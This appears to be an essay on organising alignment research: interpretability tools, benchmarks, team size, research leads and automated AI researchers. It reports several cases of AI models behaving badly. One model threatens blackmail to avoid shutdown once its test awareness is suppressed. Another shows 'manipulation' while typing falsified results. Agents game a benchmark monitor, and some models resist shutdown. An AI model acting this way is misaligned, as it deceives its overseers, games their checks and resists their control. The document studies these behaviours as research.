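*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's systems work separately and unconsciously, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where many systems can use it. People can usually put this information into words, so the researchers looked for activations in Claude that were ready to be put into words and asked whether these also played the other roles of a workspace.

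Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. They took the average over 1,000 prompts. This removes effects peculiar to one context and leaves the model's general tendency to say something. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into scores for each token in its vocabulary. The highest scores give a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Unlike an SAE, the J-lens needs no trained dictionary, and its directions come already labelled with tokens.

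One test used a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens found it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the model answered six instead of eight. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model seems to use one route to answer questions about the language and another to write in it.

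The researchers call the set of these directions the J-space. Anthropic says in its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Removing its most active contents left the model fluent and able to answer multiple-choice questions, but almost eliminated its multi-step reasoning. According to Hugging Face, however, swapping one concept for another, such as one country for another, produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 53%.

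The most safety-relevant results came from commercial models. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down, but it never resorts to blackmail. The J-lens revealed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the work, thought the effect was probably real but warned that suppressing the directions might also change the outcome just by making the model less likely to write those words.

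Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the J-lens is enough for monitoring a model. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, people can't make sense of some of its readings, and a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space.

### Would a small group have reached the same results?

The idea of using SAEs did not need a large team, and a small group reached the first result. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues reported that SAEs could find interpretable features in language models, a month before Anthropic's paper with 25 authors. Templeton and colleagues credit both papers with starting the surge of interest. By May 2024, Cunningham had joined the larger effort at Anthropic as a co-author of the Sonnet paper.

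It is harder to imagine five people producing the Sonnet result. Nobody knew whether SAEs would work on a commercial-size model, and studying a small model more carefully could not settle the question. The team also found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, so a group with little computing power would systematically miss them. According to Hugging Face's article, even the Gemma Scope researchers, who released a large public set of SAEs, name the cost of training such sets as a barrier outside large laboratories. But much of what this work required was money and computing power, and a well-funded group of five would have been much better placed to do it than an unfunded group of 50.

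The global workspace paper gives the opposite impression. It has 16 authors, but Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey conceived the method, called the J-lens, and Gurnee and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote its first version. The J-lens builds on published techniques, in particular the "logit lens", which applies a model's final step directly to its middle layers, and earlier work by other researchers that also averaged Jacobians. Some of the findings had precedents too. Another group had already used the logit lens to find the unspoken middle step of a two-step question and to change the answer by editing that step.

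Nanda tested how much of the paper depended on Anthropic's resources. With two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. They confirmed that swapping concepts changed the model's reports, although the effect was weak, and had moderate success getting it to hold a concept in mind on request. The multilingual results replicated well, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. In the two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the test did not show that the model used the middle step.

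The replication also took little compute. Nanda reports that ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000, and that a J-lens for a much larger open model, with 397 billion parameters, took about an hour on eight GPUs with four prompts. In the Hugging Face article, one person working alone ran the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and found "spiders" at the top of the list in three of the middle layers. These results make it hard to argue that the central finding required a large engineering team.

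They do not prove that a small group would have discovered it. Nanda's group had an advance draft of the paper, and repeating a method is much easier than inventing it. Anthropic's team also ran many more experiments than three people could easily have managed, several of them using SAEs and related networks that two other team members had trained. Nanda already suspected that something like this workspace existed, but he thought the amount of evidence should convince even sceptics. A small group might have had the same idea and published a few suggestive examples, which other researchers could reasonably have ignored.

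Some of the work also required access to an unreleased model. Only Anthropic could use the J-lens to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, when the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed falsified results into a file. Outsiders can study how training changes an open model, but they can inspect an unreleased commercial model only if its developer lets them. If future models behave in ways that today's open models do not, this access will matter more than the number of engineers.

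The engineering argument may be weaker than it was in 2024. Nanda found that a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, could reproduce the J-lens fairly well from the paper alone, although he recommends checking its work. If such agents can also build shuffles and data pipelines, they will reduce the fixed engineering work that favoured one team of 18 over three teams of six. Teams would still have to pay for computing and get access to models. Merging academic groups would help them share the computing bill, but it would not let them study Claude. A company could give a group of three access to its models without asking anyone to abandon an agenda.

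## What do shared tools and common standards add?

Teams can avoid duplicating engineering work by merging, or by having one team do the work and share the result. In the earlier example, six teams of 20 needed 60 engineers in total for upkeep, while a single team of 120 needed only ten. Suppose instead that ten of the 120 people build a common tool, and that each of the six teams then needs only two engineers to run it. Upkeep then takes 22 people, which frees 38 for research while keeping the teams separate, compared with the 50 that merging would free.

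Those numbers are invented. Interpretability is a good place to look for real ones, because researchers there have released trained SAEs, websites and code that anyone can use.

### What a user no longer has to build

The largest release came from Google DeepMind. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open language models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. They cover three places in every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The project used over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, more than 200 times the amount Anthropic had to shuffle for its one-layer model. The team also built a system of shared data servers, because training a single SAE on the 9B model at full speed meant reading more than a gigabyte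 per second from disk. Users can download the SAEs for free without repeating this work.

The user also inherits the team's choices. For example, Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations only in groups of about a million, while Anthropic had worked hard to shuffle all of theirs. Lieberum's team guessed that a complete shuffle would not help much, but did not check systematically.

Google later released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). It includes transcoders, which are related to SAEs and help with circuit tracing because they imitate what part of a layer computes.

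Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced in March 2024, saves people from building their own interface. It hosts an interactive demonstration of Gemma Scope, so visitors can look through its features in a browser. Anthropic's engineers had to build the equivalent for Claude 3 Sonnet themselves.

In 2025, Anthropic released open-source code for circuit tracing, along with a notebook of examples and a viewer on Neuronpedia. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space interview about the release, the methods paper's lead author says that people can do interpretability research without a large cluster, and can sometimes load an open model on a laptop. He was talking about the field in general, and circuit tracing still requires a dictionary trained for the model being studied.

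Code libraries save a lot of programming, though less computing. For instance, the library dictionary_learning contains ready-made training methods for SAEs, and one group adapted them to train over 200 SAEs in seven designs. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team called good tooling essential, especially for saving a model's activations and changing them while it runs. The team published notes on its own solutions, which it said were not specific to SAEs.

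### What stays expensive

Gemma Scope made some questions easy to study, but others are about as hard as before. The release covers only three of the 27B model's 46 layers. Most of the other SAEs are for base models, which haven't yet been trained to be chatbots. Someone who wants to know what makes the 9B chatbot refuse a request can use SAEs at three of its 42 layers. The 9B base model has SAEs at every layer, but it may not refuse requests at all.

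Using these SAEs also takes far less computing and storage than replacing them. The release consists of trained weights, so a researcher who wants to try a different kind of dictionary still has to generate the activations. According to Lieberum and colleagues' figures, storing the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of the 9B model takes about 100 tebibytes. A researcher with a new use for the existing SAEs needs almost none of that storage.

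Lieberum and colleagues point out that probes and steering vectors were never expensive in this way. Free SAEs therefore removed a cost disadvantage of one method rather than making all interpretability cheaper, and this may have drawn people towards that method. The many outputs that Arb Research listed under sparse coding in 2025 fit that explanation but don't establish it, since SAEs were already popular when Gemma Scope came out.

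### What the benchmarks measure

A common standard should save researchers from arguing about whether two results are comparable. When Gemma Scope appeared, the field had no agreed way to measure the quality of an SAE. Most papers reported how accurately an SAE copied a model's activations for a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) thought this was too narrow and put together eight measures in *SAEBench*.

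| Measure | What earns a good score |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well when the SAE's copy replaces its real activations |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a feature, then use the description to predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | One feature, or a few, is enough to detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | A feature for a general concept does not skip cases that a narrower feature covers |
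| Unlearning | Suppressing some features removes knowledge of one subject and leaves the rest |
| RAVEL | Researchers can change one fact about something without changing related facts |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on the wrong clue, such as gender when it should identify a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting the features for one category harms detection of that category and no other |

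Loss recovered is (H\* − H₀)/(H − H₀), where H is the model's normal prediction error, H\* is its error when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's copy, and H₀ is its error when they set those activations to zero. If H were 2, H\* were 2.4 and H₀ were 10, the SAE would recover 95% of the loss. In RAVEL, by contrast, researchers transfer some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

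The extra measures exposed a problem that the usual one missed. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, they reconstructed activations more accurately and individual features became easier to describe, but most designs became worse at keeping concepts separate. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time. It did best on five of the eight measures at ordinary levels of sparsity, but a group that looked only at reconstruction would probably have rejected it because it was slightly less accurate on that measure than some other designs.

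However, SAEBench mainly ranks SAEs against one another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which they kept for coverage. A laboratory could use the rankings to choose the best SAE without learning whether a different method would suit its purpose better.

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares different methods on two tracks, which together cover four tasks and five models. In the first track, researchers look for the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that matter most for a task. In the second, they start from a variable that the model should need for the task and look for where the model stores it. They test an answer by changing the stored value and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

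On the second track, the best method was distributed alignment search, a supervised method in which researchers specify the variable to look for. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. SAEs learn their features without this supervision, so it is not very surprising that they did worse than a supervised method. Their tie with neurons is more damaging, because people train SAEs to get something better than neurons.

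Several teams have since competed on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on the second track from methods that added nonlinear functions or small neural networks. Advocates of common standards hope for this kind of progress, although part of the gain could come from the added networks solving some of the task themselves. MIB also depends on tasks for which researchers can say in advance what the model should be tracking. Such a task would be much harder to write for deception, where researchers do not know what the right answer looks like.

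### How a score can rise without progress

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later tested the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He explains that researchers improve SAEs by making small design changes and building on the ones that score better. If the scores are unreliable, he writes, "effort flows into changes that look better on a noisy proxy but are not".

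He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference in the scores had to be noise. Some measures were very stable, but targeted probe perturbation was not. With 50 features deleted, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the average itself, before a single run of each could reliably separate them.

Next he followed SAEs through training. When the test deleted 500 features, scores on both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He also trained four slight variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. On several measures, the best variant was different for each starting point. He could confidently tell the variants apart on only seven of 34 scores, and four of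 those seven measured reconstruction, the kind of measure SAEBench was meant to supplement.

For the last test, Chanin used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. He included a perfect SAE with those features built in. On spurious correlation removal at a standard setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained. With 500 deletions, SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

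These results weaken some of SAEBench's conclusions. Karvonen and colleagues had listed spurious correlation removal among the measures that showed clear differences between designs, with Matryoshka-type SAEs ahead by 30–40%. The case for Matryoshka doesn't depend on that measure alone, and Chanin found that the measures agreed fairly well when the SAEs were very different. But they were nearly useless for comparing similar SAEs, which is what researchers usually want to do.

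*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points to what may be a deeper problem with automated interpretability. A random network has learned nothing, so a metric that scores it as highly as a trained one can't show that the features explain what the trained network learned.

A shared metric can thus mislead a whole field at once, whereas ten groups with private metrics would at least make different mistakes. But Chanin could check everyone's measures in one paper only because everyone used the same ones. He also found a way to improve them, since the most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five. SAEBench had been out for 14 months by then, so anyone who had chosen a design by its scores on the faulty measures may have to reconsider.

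### Does agreement help a field?

The broader argument for standards is that a field whose members agree gets more done. Jeffrey Pfeffer, who studies organisations at Stanford, argued this about his own field in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (1993). He defines a field's "paradigm development" as its level of technical certainty and consensus, and collects evidence that fields with more of it do better. Physics and chemistry departments received far more money than sociology and political science departments, even after allowing for their size and quality. The degree of consensus was the most important factor in whether academics did research alone or in groups. Journals in the physical and biological sciences typically accepted at least 60% of submissions, while those in several social sciences accepted 20% or less, so social scientists spent much more time revising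 and resubmitting.

Pfeffer thinks these advantages reinforce themselves, because agreement brings money for larger projects, whose results make further agreement easier. He also thinks elites who control journals and appointments impose some of the agreement. He cites political science as evidence that a field's subject matter doesn't fully determine how much its members agree. It ranked last for consensus in a survey from the early 1970s, then adopted many of the methods and assumptions of economics, and by 1993 he considered it one of the more developed social sciences.

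Most of this evidence is about money and working conditions, and it doesn't show whether the fields that agreed also learned more. The cause could also run the other way, since physicists may agree because their methods work. Pfeffer describes how researchers in population ecology, a branch of organisation studies, used the same statistical method, often with the same computer program, agreed on which problems came next, and hurried to publish before others made their work obsolete. He takes the hurry as a sign of a well-developed paradigm. But researchers who had agreed on a mistaken method would behave the same way, and a popular library and a shared benchmark would help them do it.

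Albert Cannella and Ramona Paetzold replied the next year in *Pfeffer's Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (1994). They argue that knowledge is socially constructed, so nobody can be sure enough of the truth to justify excluding other views. They also argue that enforced consensus would make knowledge stagnate, and they would take high consensus as a sign that progress had already slowed. They read Pfeffer as proposing that a small elite should control publication. This seems too strong, because he describes elites doing so in other fields and says he isn't recommending a particular trade-off. John Van Maanen made a similar protest in *Style as theory* (1995), calling theory too important to leave to a few self-appointed experts.

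The claim about social construction is weaker for neural networks, where a researcher can delete a feature and see what happens. But the worry about enforced consensus doesn't depend on that claim. Reviewers who insisted on good SAEBench scores could have rejected good work even though some SAEs really were better than others.

Pfeffer warned that without more agreement, organisation studies could easily be taken over by a rival such as economics. More than ten years later, *Making a life in the field of organization science* (2007) observed that "many flowers are still blooming". The field seems to have survived without the consensus he wanted, although nobody can say what it would have learned if it had reached one.

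His most useful point for alignment is his qualification that disagreement about theories and methods does no harm if people agree on the fundamental questions and on how to settle disputes. By that standard, a field needs some consensus but not a small number of agendas.

Interpretability researchers have tried to write down their common questions in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which has 29 authors from 19 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and several small non-profits. The goals they name include monitoring AI systems for dangerous thinking, predicting what models will do in new situations, and extracting knowledge that models have but people lack. They divide the obstacles into problems with the methods, problems in applying them, and social problems such as turning technical results into policy.

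It is less clear how far the 29 authors agree. According to a note under the abstract, the review is a synthesis by Apollo Research, on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author. The review also leaves the choice of method open. One of its headings states that current ways of breaking a network into parts, which include SAEs, "lack solid theoretical foundations", so an author could sign the review while thinking that SAEs were the wrong approach. The authors seem to share a set of questions, which is half of what Pfeffer asks for. MIB is a small start on the other half, because people who prefer different methods can use it to settle some of their disputes.

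Alignment as a whole is further from meeting his conditions. Control and reverse engineering, for example, address such different questions that no benchmark could easily rank them.

### Can agendas share tools without merging?

If tools can serve many agendas, the savings from sharing them are no reason to have fewer agendas. How well this argument works depends on the tool. Code for saving and changing a model's activations is useful for SAEs, probes, steering vectors and the J-lens. Trained SAEs are useful to fewer people, though sometimes outside their own agenda. Google DeepMind's team used SAEs to analyse existing steering vectors and found that they could sometimes build better ones from SAE features, but struggled to in other cases. SAEBench is of little use to anyone who doesn't work on SAEs, and researchers who monitor a model's written reasoning need none of these tools.

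The tools that save the most work tend to be the most specialised. Gemma Scope saves its users a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, but only if they are studying SAE features in Gemma. A general library saves each user perhaps a few months of programming.

In the example of the six teams, the benefit of the common tool depends on how many teams can use it. The tool took ten people to build and saved eight engineers for each team that used it. If all six teams can use it, the field frees 38 people. If only three can, it frees 14, and if only one can, it loses two. The tool therefore saves more people than it took to build once two teams use it, and no team has to give up its agenda. Building it takes a large enough group, but that group can be a small part of the field. Gemma Scope, for example, has ten authors, who had access to Google's computers.

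## Does expertise build up when researchers work on the same agenda?

A small group can write a tool the whole field uses, but its members also know things they can't put into code. The case for concentration assumes that people who stay with one problem pick up this knowledge from each other and get further together. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work, questioned this in 2023, writing that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers would let it finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, adding one such person to another's project rarely sped it up much. He said he had tried several ways of getting people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

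Soares argued that the range of possible approaches is extremely broad, and that the few people with a promising intuition about alignment mostly have different ones, so each newcomer takes a new direction. He didn't think anyone was doing something wrong. In his toy model, each of these people's approaches would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. The field would then need 30 years from the day the first of them started, however many others joined.

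This claim is about people who can lead research, and it doesn't settle whether an engineer can speed up someone else's plan. Soares also thought that work close to the observed behaviour of today's models was easier to divide, because many people can make observations at once. He thought conceptual work was harder to divide and, at worst, might have to wait for a new generation of researchers who had grown up with a half-finished version of the theory.

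### Replies to Soares

The most persuasive reply in the comments gave two counterexamples, mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check). Each had several groups working on it and had grown substantially in a couple of years. The commenter expected more such growth, because better AI systems would make the dangers clearer and make theoretical questions testable. That has largely happened, judging by the number of people Arb Research now counts in empirical agendas. Growth alone doesn't refute Soares, since 200 people can work on an agenda without finishing it any sooner than 100 would. Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet is better evidence against him, because its engineers and researchers clearly divided up one project.

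The same commenter thought the problem was partly a habit that researchers could change. They could form their own views, use them to rule out the agendas they found implausible, and then give more weight to other people's judgement when choosing among the rest. The commenter also suggested that a direction may not be very productive if someone has pushed it for years without recruiting anybody. That is possible, but a theory's difficulty could be both why it needs more people and why it fails to attract them.

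Another commenter objected to the standard Soares had set. A thousand people can build a nuclear power station, the commenter argued, but nobody believes that one person would take a thousand times as long, or that a million people would finish a thousand times sooner. Coordinating people is a separate skill that good researchers often lack, and even professionals repeatedly fail at it. This is a fair objection to the figure of a quarter of the time. It also offers another explanation for Soares's failures, which may have had more to do with management than with alignment.

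Someone else changed the toy model to assume that most directions lead nowhere and that nobody knows which until somebody has tried them. Each new researcher then raises the chance that at least one person is on a good path. This supports having many agendas, even if Soares is right that researchers don't speed each other up.

*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* offers another explanation for why the work doesn't accumulate. It argues that too much of it consists of long chains of reasoning from personal intuitions instead of established scientific theories. If so, putting more people on one agenda would do little good until they had a firmer foundation. This would also explain why interpretability has been easier to divide among researchers, since two people with different intuitions about a network can still delete the same feature and look at the result.

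### The shortage of research leads

Soares's observation fits well with Ryan Kidd's claim in a 2023 memo that research leads, who can set and own a direction, are the scarcest people. Kidd thought that engineers and other contributors were relatively easy to train or hire. Bootcamps can teach them in large numbers because many people know the machine learning needed to tutor, and tutors don't need to know alignment. Contributors also don't have to share the organisation's values as closely as leads do, so there are more candidates. A lead needs a view of how AI might go wrong and how the research would help, and has to revise that view when the technology changes.

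Kidd's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He wrote that Redwood Research shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers. MIRI had stopped hiring for a long time, but took on five people as soon as one particular researcher joined. Few new organisations had appeared despite enormous interest in the field. He also wanted organisations to stay small because management capacity was limited.

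A shortage of leads doesn't by itself favour concentration, because it limits both the number of agendas a field can run and the number of people who can work on each. Suppose a field of 1,000 people has 50 leads, and each can direct eight others. The field can then make good use of 450 people, whether they form 50 agendas of nine people or ten agendas of 45 with five leads each. The other 550 would have nobody to direct them. Seventy agendas would be too many, since 20 of them would have no lead. With ten agendas, if the leads spent a fifth of their time agreeing on a common direction, the field would lose the equivalent of ten leads, and if Soares is right they might never agree.

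One way to ease the shortage is to separate managing research from directing it. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd, still calls research management a substantial bottleneck, but adds that good managers often don't need to be great researchers. Some come from project management or executive coaching. If managers like these allowed each lead to direct 16 people, the field in the example could use 850 of its 1,000 people. This modestly favors larger teams, because a group of five can hardly justify a full-time manager.

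The shortage seems to have lasted. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, even when they could afford to hire them. They therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with a candidate. At some larger organisations, internal limits on headcount prevented them from hiring people they could have supervised. Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, and MATS has some interest in the conclusion because its income depends on training researchers.

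*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of sources collected in April 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people graduate from research fellowships in 2026. If each then needed only a tenth of a senior researcher's time, they would occupy at least 200 senior researchers full-time. The review agrees with Teichman about senior researchers, but it relies partly on his interviews. It found no systematic data on whether the field lacks leaders and founders, although many people say it does.

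### What a sustained agenda passes on

If an agenda lasts long enough, its researchers can train its future leads. Kidd thought that mentorship was the best way to produce leads, because mentors have a lot of knowledge that is hard to get otherwise. Their students get quick feedback, avoid predictable mistakes and see sooner where the gaps are. A newcomer to interpretability, for example, could easily have missed the weakness that Neel Nanda noticed in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

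Some of this knowledge is about what didn't work. Anthropic's team published its unsuccessful attempt to improve the penalty for using features, but a team probably has many smaller failures that nobody writes up. A new colleague can hear about these from the rest of the team, while an outsider might spend a month repeating one. Gavin thought the field as a whole lacked this way of building on earlier work.

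An agenda can build expertise without a large share of the field. A newcomer needs a good mentor, some colleagues and enough time. Ten people who work on an agenda for five years put in 50 person-years, the same as 100 people who work on it for six months, but only the ten will have been there long enough to train a second generation. Expertise is therefore mainly a reason for researchers to stay with an agenda, and they can do that in a field of many small agendas if funding is stable. Size still helps, because a two-person agenda can lose half its knowledge when one person leaves.

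Kidd also wanted newcomers to learn alongside people with other ideas. He advised them to absorb a mentor's way of thinking without deferring to it, and noted that MATS scholars had made useful criticisms of their own mentors' agendas. A field with only one agenda would have fewer people able to make such criticisms.

### How much expertise carries over

When researchers leave an agenda, they keep some of what they learned there. The best-documented case is Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which gave up the goal of completely reverse engineering networks for more practical work. The team says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its researchers' skills, tools and tastes transfer well to other safety problems. The skills it lists include working with a model's internal activations, investigating one strange behaviour in depth, and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the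 right answer. For instance, a researcher who can design a careful experiment on activations can use much the same reasoning to decide which words to change in a prompt. The team has used these skills to investigate why some models resist being shut down.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, a specialised tool that had taken the field years to develop, did no better. So the expertise that helped with this new problem was the researchers' general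 skill at working with activations.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team was explaining its own change of direction and had no comparison with researchers who had never done interpretability. The team concedes that the habit of testing hypotheses carefully is "hardly unique to interpretability". Making a steering vector from two prompts is fairly simple, and a good engineer from elsewhere could perhaps have learned it in a few weeks. The new problems were also similar to the old ones, since nearly all of them involved experiments on language models. Someone who moved from interpretability to mathematical theory would probably be able to use much less of their expertise.

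How much skill carries over from one agenda to the next matters a great deal if agendas are short-lived. Suppose it takes two years to become fully useful on an agenda, and agendas last five years, as they did in Gavin's account. Researchers who started from nothing each time would spend 40% of their careers learning. If three-quarters of their skill carried over, they would spend six months learning each later agenda, or 10% of the five years.

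Transferable expertise makes concentration less risky, because researchers who leave a failed agenda can still use some of what they learned. But it also weakens the case for concentrating. If researchers can learn most of the same skills on a neighbouring agenda, the field can build expertise without gathering everyone on one agenda. The expertise argument is strongest for knowledge useful on only one agenda, and people with that knowledge lose the most when the agenda fails.

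### What AI research agents change

All of this assumes that people do the work. In 2026, two studies tested how much of it AI agents could do and gave very different impressions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted the result to a shared forum before trying again.

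The agents had a clear target, a score made from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore close half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards balanced improvement. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4, and if any share is zero, the overall score is zero. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. To prevent shortcuts, a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

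The agents succeeded on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. On each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

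For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, since the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents' low cost still matters. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 at about $4 an hour each, excluding GPUs, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

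Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate GPU budget to answer each question and write a paper. The people who had spent months on the original papers reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six.

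In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their main weakness was outside engineering. In January, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had reported in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that three of their four attempts at automated research failed during implementation or evaluation. The two studies used different systems and tasks, so comparing their results can't measure progress.

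The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original researchers, and then gave up on them after small, poorly designed tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that there was nothing to find. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes on one of the questions, although it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

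Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The researchers published their logs and reviews so that others could check their interpretation, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. For now, the most likely explanation for the difference between the studies is that Chen and colleagues' agents had a score that always showed whether their last attempt was an improvement, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves.

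### Does cheap engineering favour smaller teams?

In the earlier example, merging six teams of 20 into one freed 50 people for research. If agents did enough of the upkeep that each project needed two engineers instead of ten, merging would free only ten people. A lead with a few colleagues and a budget for agents could then run an agenda that once needed a much larger team.

Judgement is harder for the lead to get. Chen and colleagues found that giving an agent a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference across 30 runs, but people had already supplied much of the judgement that such a project requires by choosing the ten failures and the benchmarks to measure them. Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and humans refine those methods. The problem is harder where nobody has a good benchmark. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues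 argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so both people and agents could miss systematic errors in them. A field could then become confident in a solution that doesn't work, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

Teichman's interviews support the view that judgement is becoming scarcer. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Most technical organisations also expected people who could start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. These changes could worsen the shortage of leads, because many leads learned their judgement by running experiments for someone else. If agents run those experiments, newcomers will need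 another way to learn.

Adding more agents may also add less variety than one would expect. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents usually converged on the method that dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as novel, the agents found methods that did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a broader test of behaviour, a novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So agents can explore other methods when required to, but 70 agendas staffed by copies of one model could easily share that model's blind spots.

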